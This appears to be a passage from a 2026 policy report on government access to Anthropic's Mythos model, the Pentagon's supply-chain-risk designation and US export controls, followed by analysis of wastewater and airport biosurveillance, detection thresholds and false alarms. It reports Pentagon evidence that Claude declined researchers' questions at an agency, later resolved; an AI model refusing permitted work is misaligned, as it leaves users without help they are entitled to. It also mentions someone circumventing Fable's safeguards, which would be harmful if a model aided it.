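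Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Until that declaration, the government had used the label for foreign companies suspected of helping spies, according to Reuters' *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. A judge blocked the blacklisting later in March.

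Anthropic gave the first group of selected organisations access to its Mythos model on 7 April. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, was using it before the end of the month. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose leaders were still fighting to exclude Anthropic. In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos in offensive operations, according to The Indian Express.

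The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, waited longer. On 11 June, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials were still considering whether to give CISA the model. Six days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency had received it about a week before. CISA therefore started at least five weeks after intelligence officials did. It then began scanning government code for flaws.

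President Trump had meanwhile told agencies to move faster. On 2 June he signed an executive order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists as number 14409. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against it overnight, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* sets out the main duties and deadlines:

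- Within 30 days, the Department of Homeland Security had to issue binding instructions for defending civilian networks. It also had to help agencies, states and organisations such as rural hospitals obtain AI tools for defence, including frontier models where appropriate.
- Within 30 days, the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.
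- Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to create classified tests of models' cyber abilities. They also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers share certain models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners.

The White House's executive order on frontier AI models rules out compulsory licences for new models. It also directs the government's personnel office to expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

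A month of early access is useful only to an agency that is ready to use it. CISA got Mythos about nine weeks after the first group did. With the same delay next time, the month would end about five weeks before CISA got access.

On 8 June, Trump sent national security agencies a memo urging them to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Two days later, agencies were still asking for Mythos, and the White House had not said how they might use it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). An agency can hardly prepare a contract if it doesn't know whether the White House wants it to deal with the supplier at all.

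The order's effects are harder to trace. In November CISA referred agencies to a binding directive on which security updates to install first, but MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* does not connect the directive with the order. Access widened in December, when Anthropic offered a newer version, Mythos 5.2, through a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. Public-sector security teams must first pass the company's checks, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

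| Organisation | Reported access | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first selected partners | 7 April | None |
| NSA | April | Under a month |
| CISA | About 10 June | About nine weeks |
| CERT-In (India) | By November | About seven months |
| Vetted US public-sector teams, through the government cloud | By 1 December | Nearly eight months |

The dates mark when access began, not when effective use did, as CERT-In's small experiments show. But the wait for access within one government ranged from under a month to nearly eight months.

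### Depending on a supplier and on one's own executive

The courts have not settled which suppliers an agency can safely rely on. Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that his use of one was unlawful and that he had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the rest of the federal government can still buy it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

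The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse to work at a critical moment. It produced evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and warned that people could die if Claude did so during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court's majority found the fear reasonable and did not think Anthropic's motives mattered, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

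The Pentagon's worry has some merit, since a commander or a network defender needs a tool that works under pressure. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after installation. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Much the same is true of any company that sells a closed model, so the ruling gives the Pentagon a reason to exclude almost any of them.

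The exclusion may not last. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, contractors that build defensive tools on Claude risk losing their Pentagon work, a risk they would avoid by using another company's model.

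An agency can protect itself against some of this by testing a second model in advance and keeping its own data and instructions in a form that works with either. This costs money even in years when the second model isn't needed. It would not have helped CISA much in the spring of 2026 if no other available model was as good at finding flaws. It also doesn't help when the White House will not say what it wants.

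### Depending on another state

Allied governments also risk losing access to the best AI through US export controls. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable, the version with extra safeguards that the company had released to the public. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the department reportedly acted because someone had found a way round the safeguards.

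Accounts differ on how far the shutdown affected Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic disabled both Mythos and Fable for everyone because it could not quickly sort users by nationality, whereas Reuters reports that only Fable was shut down worldwide. The report that CISA had full access to Mythos appeared on 17 June, during the shutdown, which suggests that some American agencies kept their access.

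On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July, after 19 days without it, with tighter safeguards. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to a running model, rather than on shipments of chips or copies of a model's parameters. The Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight.

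Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its own system and China built another, bringing the combined cost of the three to tens of billions of dollars. The comparison helps show why assurances between allies may not be enough. However, a national frontier model would fall behind within months unless the government kept paying for successors, whereas a navigation system stays useful for many years after launch.

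They instead recommend cheaper measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computing power for running models, and shared regional projects. A guarantee might require notice before a shutdown or exempt named hospitals and power companies from one, though the American government could still break it in an emergency. Open-weight models offer partial protection. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and the Chinese government could restrict future versions, but it could not remove a copy that a ministry had already installed.

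The danger is also smaller today than the French warning suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and installing overdue patches does not require Mythos. A government that uses a foreign model for harder work could keep an open-weight model installed and tested on its own computers. The open-weight model would do the work less well, but it could cover a gap like the one in June for far less money than training a national model.

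## Can AI-assisted biosurveillance detect a new pathogen early?

Even with the newest frontier model, a health agency could miss a new virus if no one has collected the right sample and sequenced enough of the genetic material in it. On the more favourable published estimates, sequencing a city's sewage would reveal a virus like SARS-CoV-2 when about one person in a thousand had recently caught it. Influenza is harder to detect this way, and a virus unlike any known one might go unrecognised even after it had been sequenced.

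### Where to look for a virus

Testing city sewage covers everyone connected to the sewers, including people who never see a doctor. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* (De Smedt, Cuypers and colleagues, 2026) reports that German sewage contained wild poliovirus in November 2025, genetically linked to a sample from Afghanistan, although Germany had no clinical cases. In some places, such as Belgium, SARS-CoV-2 levels in sewage changed up to a week before reported cases did.

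The drawback is that sewage dilutes human viruses. They account for roughly one in 10,000 of the genetic sequences in sewage from American cities, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026). Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the pipes.

Aircraft waste doesn't pass through those pipes. McLaren, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and his colleagues compared pooled waste from many flights into Boston with sewage from the city's treatment plant. Human viruses were typically 13 times as abundant in the aircraft waste. He estimates that if one person in a thousand had SARS-CoV-2, the sequencing needed to find it in a sample would cost about $1,000 with city sewage and $75 with aircraft waste. These results come from four days at one airport. Far fewer people contribute to an aircraft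 sample than to a sewage sample, so a rare virus may be absent from it.

Nasal swabs contain more virus and less of everything else, so a laboratory can sequence them faster, but each swab covers only one person, while air sampling can cover a whole hall. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its partners sampled the air at four American airports from October 2023 to August 2024 (O'Connor, 2026). They found influenza A in 17.2 per cent of samples, and its rise and fall largely matched national clinical data (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). They found SARS-CoV-2 in 98.3 per cent of samples, and it did not correlate significantly with the other measures. A test that is nearly always positive can hardly show whether infections are rising, though air sampling might work well for a previously absent virus.

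### Testing for known viruses or reading everything

A targeted test checks for viruses chosen in advance. The usual one, PCR, relies on primers, short pieces of genetic material that attach to a particular stretch of a virus's genome so that an enzyme can copy it many times. PCR is cheap and produces a result within hours. But if the virus has mutated where a primer should attach, the test can fail.

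Sewage tests can miss even a familiar virus. A CDC report from July 2026 describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin that February. Sewage tests detected one before anyone had reported it but missed the other, which was caused by a genotype called B3, according to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses*. B3 caused about 5 to 10 per cent of American measles cases in 2025. Health officials later released a modified laboratory procedure that detected B3 better, and the CDC recommended rechecking sewage tests against circulating viruses.

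Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, doesn't need primers for a particular virus, so it avoids this kind of mismatch. It might still have missed the Wisconsin case, because it would have had to find one patient's virus among all the bacteria.

As a compromise, laboratories can use capture probes, short strands that attach to the genes of many chosen viruses at once and pull them out of the sample before sequencing. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the cost of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at a single site before 0.01 per cent of people had caught it. Using data from one Californian study, they put the cost at $1.98 million a year without probes and $69,100 with them.

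Those probes were designed for respiratory viruses, including SARS-CoV-2. They did not target norovirus, and using them made its signal five times weaker in one study and 25 times stronger in another. Probes can also catch relatives of their targets, but De Smedt and colleagues cite a study in which probes worked only on sequences that were at least roughly 80 per cent similar. An agency looking for a truly new pathogen therefore can't rely on probes alone.

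### From a billion fragments to an alarm

A sequencer produces reads, which are short fragments of genetic code, typically 100 to 300 letters long. Analysts must then work out which organism each read came from. In Rice University's *Rice computer scientists race ahead in pathogen-detection DARPA challenge*, computer scientist Todd Treangen compares this to mixing the pieces of 10,000 jigsaws, each with 10,000 pieces, and asking which box a single piece came from.

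Ordinary software does most of this sorting. One common program, Kraken 2, cuts each read into short strings and looks them up in an index of known genomes. Another program then checks promising matches by comparing the reads with a full genome, letter by letter. If the matches include a pathogen on a watch list, the system can send an alert automatically.

CASPER, a network of American laboratories that sequences sewage, handles known pathogens this way, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. It also checks for engineered viruses. If someone inserts a foreign gene into a virus, some reads will have the virus's natural sequence at one end and foreign sequence at the other. The software flags these mixed reads, called chimeras. Laboratory handling can also join unrelated fragments by accident, so a junction that appears in several reads is stronger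 evidence of engineering than one that appears once.

Few reads from an altered virus cross a junction between inserted and original sequence. Suppose the virus's genome is 30,000 letters long and contains one inserted gene, and each read is 200 letters long. If the software needs at least 30 letters on either side to recognise a junction, a read can start at about 140 places and still identify it. The insert has two junctions, so about 280 of the 30,000 starting places would work, or just under 1 per cent. Detecting the alteration therefore takes about a hundred times as much sequencing as detecting the virus.

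After the software flags a read, a program called Outward Assembly reconstructs the surrounding genome from other reads, so that analysts can see what the foreign part is and where it is in the genome. SecureBio found an engineered cytomegalovirus in sewage this way. It was harmless and came from vaccine development at one of the sampled sites. One detection isn't enough to estimate how many altered viruses the check would miss.

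A person then has to judge whether the finding matters. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends taking another sample after any unexpected result and confirming the finding with a different method, such as PCR. Once sequencing has revealed part of a new virus's genome, a laboratory can also design PCR primers for it and check many more samples quickly.

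### Where AI comes in

No step in that chain needs a large AI model. AI could mainly help analyse the reads that remain unexplained after matching and help review suspicious ones.

*METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt. The model has seven billion parameters and works like a language model, but it learned to predict the next chunk of a genetic sequence instead of text. Its training data was more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic sequence from American sewage. A sequence that it predicts badly is unusual for sewage and may be worth a closer look.

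In one test, the model had to distinguish human-virus reads from other reads. It scored 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, against 88 for the best rival. But Liu and colleagues had labelled the virus reads by matching them to known genomes, so the test measured how well the model reproduced the results of an existing lookup.

The second test was closer to what biosurveillance needs. The model had to distinguish 5,000 sewage sequences from human, mouse and random ones. It did fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94. (F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1.) However, the sewage sequences came from the model's training data, and none of the anomalies was a new virus. Ordinary human DNA counted as an anomaly, so a sequence can be unusual in this sense without being dangerous. The volume of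 data is also a problem, because a detector that wrongly flagged one read in a thousand would produce a million false leads from a billion reads.

De Smedt and colleagues list other machine-learning tools that identify viral sequences, including the recent Metagenomics-Toolkit, and say such tools have improved accuracy. But the researchers found no standard workflow that could analyse sewage sequences and interpret the results without an expert.

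The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, imagines a more ambitious system. One model scans billions of reads and flags a few hundred. A second predicts the shapes of the proteins they encode, and an AI agent investigates each one. The agent dismisses nearly all of them but alerts a human to one that looks like haemagglutinin, the protein influenza viruses use to enter cells. Comparing shapes is attractive because proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes. However, three letters encode one building block of a protein, so a 300-letter read encodes at most 100 of the roughly 560 in haemagglutinin. The system would usually have to assemble a longer stretch for the prediction to be informative, and that takes more reads from the same virus.

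The agent's role is perhaps the most plausible part of this scheme in the near term. Reviewing a flagged read involves searching databases, reading papers and finding out, for example, whether a laboratory near the sampling site is developing a vaccine. General-purpose AI agents can already do much of this work, and a mistake at this stage is easier to catch if a person checks the conclusion.

Computing speed may not be a serious obstacle. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams had 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of data for signs that someone had released or manipulated a pathogen. Eight teams completed the final round, according to DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026). A government laboratory had prepared the data to simulate realistic cases, so the contest tested only the software, not the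 sampling and laboratory work that come before it.

AI can also search text for signs of outbreaks. The World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system gathers news articles and other public reports from around the world, sorts them by subject and helps analysts pick out possible outbreaks. This method can work where nobody samples sewage, but only after people have fallen ill and someone has written about it.

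Besides sorting reports, language models can combine scattered ones into a single account of an outbreak. In exploratory work by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, AI helped do this faster than manual review (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, 2026). The centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. The added speed is useful mainly when analysts have more reports than they can read, since a summary can't include a case that no source mentions.

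### How much sequencing it takes

Grimm and colleagues measure how visible a virus is with a quantity called RA(1%), for relative abundance at 1 per cent. It is the share of all reads that come from a virus when 1 per cent of people caught it in the past week. (For lasting infections such as HIV, it refers to 1 per cent of people having the infection.) At low levels of infection, the share of reads rises in proportion to the share of people, so:

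expected reads = total reads × RA(1%) × (share newly infected ÷ 1%)

Suppose RA(1%), the share of sequencing reads that come from a virus when 1 per cent of people caught it that week, is one in ten million. A laboratory that sequences a billion reads would then expect 100 from the virus. If only 0.1 per cent of people caught it that week, the laboratory would expect ten.

Published values differ widely from this round number and from one another. Grimm and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. For SARS-CoV-2, RA(1%) ranged from one in 2.6 billion to one in 4.2 million across studies. *Predicting Influenza Abundance in Wastewater Metagenomic Sequencing Data* applies the same method to 79 billion reads collected in Missouri and California in the winter and spring of 2023–24.

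| Virus | RA(1%) | Expected reads per billion, with 0.1% newly infected | Chance of at least one read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative virus | 1 in 10 million | 10 | Over 99% |
| SARS-CoV-2, highest estimate | 1 in 4.2 million | 24 | Over 99% |
| SARS-CoV-2, lowest estimate | 1 in 2.6 billion | 0.04 | 4% |
| Influenza A, Missouri | 1 in 71 million | 1.4 | 75% |
| Influenza A, California | 1 in 357 million | 0.28 | 24% |

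The figures in the last column are based on reads being random draws from the sample, but real samples vary more than that. They are also based on finding only one read, which is seldom enough to identify a virus with confidence. Grimm and colleagues require 100 in their main estimates. At the Missouri rate, with 0.1 per cent of people newly infected, a laboratory would need about 71 billion reads to collect 100 from influenza A.

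The highest SARS-CoV-2 estimate is more than 600 times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from the sewers, where rainwater, temperature and travel time affect how much virus survives, and some probably comes from laboratory methods. Copying a good laboratory's procedure could therefore improve sensitivity more than any AI model now available.

Better software could still help by lowering the number of reads needed to identify a pathogen. If an AI model could reliably identify a dangerous virus from 10 reads instead of 100, the laboratory could detect it at the same stage of the outbreak with a tenth of the sequencing.

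### How much time an earlier detection saves

Suppose sewage sequencing detects a virus when 0.1 per cent of people have caught it, and the alternative detects it at 1 per cent. Infections have to grow tenfold in between, which takes about 3.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10). If they double every three days, the earlier detection saves ten days. The laboratory's turnaround, meaning the time from taking a sample to getting the result, has to come off that:

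lead time = doubling time × log₂(later share ÷ earlier share) − turnaround

If the alternative also has a turnaround, only the difference between the two counts.

| Turnaround | Lead time if infections double every 3 days | If they double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 8 days | 21 days |
| 7 days | 3 days | 16 days |
| 14 days | 4 days too late | 9 days |

Laboratory delays matter most when an epidemic grows quickly. If infections double every three days and results take a week, an outbreak that has infected 0.1 per cent of people at sampling will have infected 0.5 per cent by the time of the alarm. Weekly sampling adds another three and a half days on average, because a virus may become detectable at any point between samples.

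Under the same formula, doubling the number of reads halves the share of people who must be infected before detection, so the pathogen is detected one doubling time earlier. In a fast epidemic, that is three days. Cutting three days from the turnaround would gain as much time and might be cheaper.

The 1 per cent figure for the alternative may underestimate how early doctors would notice an outbreak. In a city of a million people, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 infections. Suppose one infected person in twenty becomes seriously ill, nine days after catching the virus. With infections doubling every three days, only 125 of the 1,000 caught it nine or more days ago, so about six are seriously ill. Doctors might well notice six strange cases of pneumonia in one hospital, but probably not if each case were in a different hospital. Sequencing has a much bigger advantage with a virus that spreads for weeks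 before anyone feels ill.

Testing at airports could give earlier warning of a virus from abroad. IFP projects that a programme of nasal swabs at 20 American airports would detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015 per cent of air travellers. Testing aircraft wastewater at six airports would detect it before it had infected 0.04 per cent. Infections would need 1.4 doublings to grow from the first level to the second, which takes about four days in a fast epidemic. IFP's target turnaround is also shorter for swabs (under 24 hours, compared with 48 for wastewater). These thresholds come from simulations, and nobody has yet observed such a system reaching them. They also refer to travellers, who may have a much higher or lower infection rate than the city where they land.

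### What sewage networks have found so far

CASPER is the largest practical test of deep sequencing. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people in nine states. The laboratories took the samples between December 2023 and December 2025 and sequenced about a billion pairs of reads from each, with one read from each end of a fragment. The results followed the trends in clinical data and PCR tests for SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections.

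In a related study of 78 weekly samples, the reads contained H5N1 bird flu in the spring of 2024 and an unexpected amount of influenza C the following winter, according to PREreview, a site that publishes reviews of draft papers. A laboratory that tested only for the usual winter viruses would probably have missed both. But for SARS-CoV-2, the read counts explained less than half of the variation in a PCR-based measure of the same virus. That is enough to show that a virus is present, but less useful for judging how fast it is spreading.

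Targeted sequencing has the longer record. The American national sewage programme received more than 86,000 samples with both SARS-CoV-2 concentrations and sequences in 2023 and 2024, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*. The programme found the variant BA.2.86 in several states within weeks of its first identification in August 2023. But the laboratories already knew which virus to look for, and only the variant was new. H5N1 and influenza C were also known viruses with genomes on file.

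### Viruses with no close match on file

About 41 per cent of the reads used to train METAGENE-1 matched nothing in the reference database. Most of these presumably come from harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued, but some could come from a new virus. Larger databases would match more reads, though De Smedt and colleagues warn that loosely checked entries lead to more misidentified viruses.

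This matching might miss AI-designed sequences, just as the screening of DNA orders might. The more of a virus has been changed, the harder it is to detect. If a designer rewrites one gene and leaves the rest, most reads still match the natural virus, and some cross a junction that CASPER's check could flag. If the whole genome is unfamiliar, neither matching nor the junction check can detect it.

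One way to detect a new pathogen is to track how quickly a genetic sequence becomes more common, without having to identify it. A sequence that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week, so 2 reads in one weekly sample would become about 10 in the next and 50 in the one after. Few harmless microbes would keep growing that fast across several cities. But this method needs two or three weekly samples to reveal the pattern, and by then the outbreak is 5 to 25 times as large as when the first reads appeared.

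The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is looking for other ways to detect biological threats early. In July 2026 it announced research challenges that included this goal, as reported in HSToday's *DHS S&T Announces New Genesis Mission Challenges to Safeguard America’s Future*. On 8 September it opened the *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), a three-stage competition with $999,990 in prizes and a closing date of 14 October. Entrants had to develop AI that could find known, novel and unknown threats in metagenomic data by recognising features that such threats share. Two weeks later, DHS officials said that emerging technologies were forcing the department to rethink how it detects biological agents, according to Graham (2026) in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*.

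Britain has a similar competition, worth up to £2 million, for portable detectors and computational tools for traditional and novel threats, according to Digital Watch's *UK Defence Innovation opens Biosecurity Frontiers competition with up to £2 million*. The winning projects were due to start in September 2026 and run for up to a year, so the last results would arrive around September 2027. A health agency would still have to test anything that worked on its own samples before relying on it.

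## Does an early biological warning lead to early action?

An early warning saves time only if someone acts on it. After a laboratory reports a positive result, officials have to confirm it, tell the local health department, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Measles provides a useful record of these steps because many American health agencies began testing sewage for it during the 2025 outbreaks and could compare the results with later cases.

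### How much warning officials got

In May 2025 Colorado began testing sewage for measles twice a week at 21 treatment plants. In August it found the virus at a plant serving 90,000 people in Mesa County, where doctors had reported no cases that year. Jensen, Gidfar and colleagues (2026), in *Wastewater Surveillance for Measles Virus During a Measles Outbreak*, reconstruct what happened before and after the detection.

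| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25–26 July | An infected local family meets two young co-workers |
| Late July | Three of the family seek medical care, but nobody completes a measles test |
| 4 and 6 August | Plant staff take the two sewage samples that later test positive |
| 7 August | The first co-worker falls ill |
| 9 August | The laboratory reports a weak positive from the first sample |
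| 11 August | It reports a strong positive from the second, and the county hears the same day |
| 13 August | The county learns of the first suspected patient |
| 15 August | Officials identify the second co-worker as a patient |

The sewage that tested positive was sampled about a week before doctors confirmed the cases, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Each result took five days, so the county had only two days' warning, and the first co-worker was already ill when the result arrived.

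The county used the two days to plan extra staffing. It could not begin tracing contacts, because a sewage sample doesn't identify anyone. Once the patients appeared, 27 county and five state employees interviewed them and looked for people they might have infected, The Colorado Sun reports. Investigators found five more cases among 225 contacts at home and in health facilities.

The outbreak stopped at seven recognised patients, but it is hard to know how much the warning contributed. The county had been preparing for measles for months. Officials identified the first co-worker six days after he or she fell ill, and the second after one day. The faster identification might reflect greater alertness, or just that the two worked together.

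A better opportunity had come in late July, when doctors took samples from the infected family for a measles test. The chemicals for the test were scarce nationwide, and the request was cancelled after one family member tested positive for a streptococcal infection. A completed test might have revealed the outbreak before the sewage plant took its first positive sample.

Warning times vary a good deal. In one of the Wisconsin cases from February 2026, the laboratory detected measles in wastewater only hours before the state heard about the patient, who was already isolating at home, according to Pray, Roguet and colleagues in *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*. CIDRAP's *Look to the sewers* (2026) reports that cases in one New Mexico county began 12 days after the sewage signal. *From Elimination to Uncertainty*, by the Association of Public Health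 Laboratories, puts the lead over clinical confirmation in the 2025 Texas outbreak at one to three weeks.

### When a weak signal is enough

Oregon seems to have missed a much longer warning. In 2024 it had 31 measles cases, nearly all in an outbreak that included a close-knit community whose members did not readily seek medical care. Sewage testing should be especially useful in such a place, but the state was not yet testing sewage for measles. In July and August 2025, Falender, Sutton and colleagues tested 94 stored samples and found the virus in 20 (*Retrospective Analysis of Wild-Type Measles Virus in Wastewater During a Measles Outbreak*, 2026). The earliest positive sample dated from 3 April 2024, ten weeks before the first confirmed patient fell ill.

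It is less clear whether officials would have acted in April if they had seen the result. Digital PCR, the method used in both states, divides a sample into thousands of compartments and counts those that contain the virus. Oregon's early positives were scattered, and each had fewer than three positive compartments. Stronger signals began on 12 June, the day after the first confirmed patient fell ill. A state that waited for a strong signal, as Colorado did before alerting Mesa County, would have had no lead time.

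Falender and colleagues did not sequence the viruses, so some of the early positives may have been unrelated to the outbreak. Negative results were also unreliable. Oregon recorded eight more cases after its last positive sample, and in Colorado a sample from 18 August was negative although people kept falling ill until 27 August.

Many places still start testing sewage too late to get any warning. According to CDC's *National Wastewater Surveillance of Wild-type Measles Virus to Support Measles Outbreak Response*, 25 states and other jurisdictions started testing for measles before they had a confirmed case in 2025, while 18 started afterwards. Another 15 were testing but had not yet found a case.

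### Why most alarms about rare events are false

An agency that acts on weak signals will have more false alarms. Suppose a country tests 1,000 sites every day for a rare pathogen, and one test in 10,000 gives a false positive. It will average 36.5 false alarms a year. If a real event comes once a decade and the system always catches it, the country will have 365 false alarms and one real one over ten years.

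Each site would raise a false alarm about once every 27 years, so the local officials who receive one will probably never have handled one before. The national agency would receive one every ten days and might stop taking them seriously.

A second test helps enormously if its errors are independent of the first test's errors:

| Second test | False alarms left per decade | Chance that an alarm is real |
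|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 0.3% |
| Independent, with 1 false positive in 100 | 3.7 | 22% |
| Independent, with 1 false positive in 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Fooled by whatever caused half of the first test's errors | About 183 | 0.5% |

A second test adds almost nothing, however accurate it is, if the same things cause false alarms in both tests, so a mediocre but independent test can be more valuable. The table assumes that neither test misses a real event. If each caught 90 per cent of real events, requiring both to be positive would catch only 81 per cent. Confirmation also takes time. Colorado's second result came two days after the first, which would matter in a fast epidemic.

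Since 2003, the American BioWatch programme has sampled the air in big cities for a few bacteria and viruses that an attacker might release. Laboratories test the filters with PCR and run further PCR tests on any positive. By 2015, BioWatch had about 600 collectors in more than 30 places and cost nearly $87 million a year, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. From 2003 to 2014 it declared 149 alarms, none of which came from an attack or a threat to public health.

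If 600 collectors had run every day for those 12 years, that would be one false alarm in about 18,000 tests, a better rate than in the example above. Most of the alarms came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularaemia. The second round of tests looked for different stretches of the dangerous bacterium's DNA, but the relative could test positive in both rounds, so a second positive was not independent confirmation. In December 2012 BioWatch added tests that could distinguish the two bacteria, and it had no more alarms through 2014. GAO cautions that the yearly number had varied a lot before then for unexplained reasons.

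Measles alarms in 2025 were more likely to be real because measles was already spreading. The CDC counted 143 positives among more than 27,000 sewage samples. At one false positive per 10,000 tests, only about three of the 143 would be false. But even a true positive may not require much action. Sewage in Chaves County, New Mexico, tested positive and no cases followed, perhaps because an infectious person had only passed through.

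Independent tests can also catch what the usual one misses. In Wisconsin's other case, the standard sewage test did not detect the virus in any of the eight samples, but a different PCR test and metagenomic sequencing both did. The laboratory ran these extra tests only because it already knew about the patient, so they gave no early warning.

AI may help separate real alarms from false ones, but BioWatch's planned replacement shows how hard this is. The sensors reacted to biological material in the air, and pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could set them off. The Department of Homeland Security hoped that machine learning would filter out this ordinary background. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) found it too early to tell whether this would work, since nobody had developed and used such software to detect biological threats in a civilian city. BioWatch's data also contained no real attack for the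 software to learn from. The department later paused the project pending an assessment, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. In 2026 it was still offering $10 million in grants for the old system, as DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) shows.

### What an alarm justifies

Officials do not have to choose between ignoring an alarm and closing a city. A measure is worth taking when:

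chance that the alarm is real × harm avoided if it is real > cost of the measure

If the chance that a warning is real is one in 366, spending $5,000 on extra samples and calls to hospitals makes sense only when it would avoid more than $1.8 million of harm in a real event. Closing an airport at a cost of $20 million would have to avoid more than $7.3 billion of harm. If an independent second test raises the chance to 96 per cent, the closure has to avoid only about $21 million. An agency can therefore start with cheap measures while it waits for confirmation, roughly as Mesa County did when it planned its staffing.

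Officials still have to agree on a threshold for acting, preferably before an alarm. After a BioWatch alarm, a local committee assesses it and usually joins a national conference call one or two hours later. Officials may also want more laboratory work and a review of known threats. They then have to work out who was exposed, where to hand out medicine and how to get it there. GAO found that how long these steps take could vary from place to place, and it could not tell whether the department's training exercises made any difference.

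A faster detector may even lead to more deaths if it takes money from the response. GAO cites Wein and Craft's model of an anthrax attack, in which detecting the attack in two days and taking ten more to distribute medicine led to more deaths than detecting it in five days and taking two more to distribute medicine. In a separate model from Sandia National Laboratories, detecting a disease in 4 hours instead of 36 made little difference to the outcome if the incubation period was more than a week.

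These are models, and the Sandia one assumes that the system detects the attack. But the same reasoning applies to AI. A tool that shortens sequence analysis by a day is worth no more than a warehouse that delivers medicine a day sooner, and the warehouse also helps when a doctor is the first to raise the alarm.

### Getting the alarm to someone who can act

The CDC leads national disease surveillance in the United States, which has about 3,000 health departments. However, local departments generally make the first investigations, and states share their data with the CDC voluntarily. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) reports the views of 18 experts, who said that no central authority could direct surveillance across federal agencies. They suggested a leadership group covering human and animal health. The group would have more authority in the White House but better protection from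 political change in a department.

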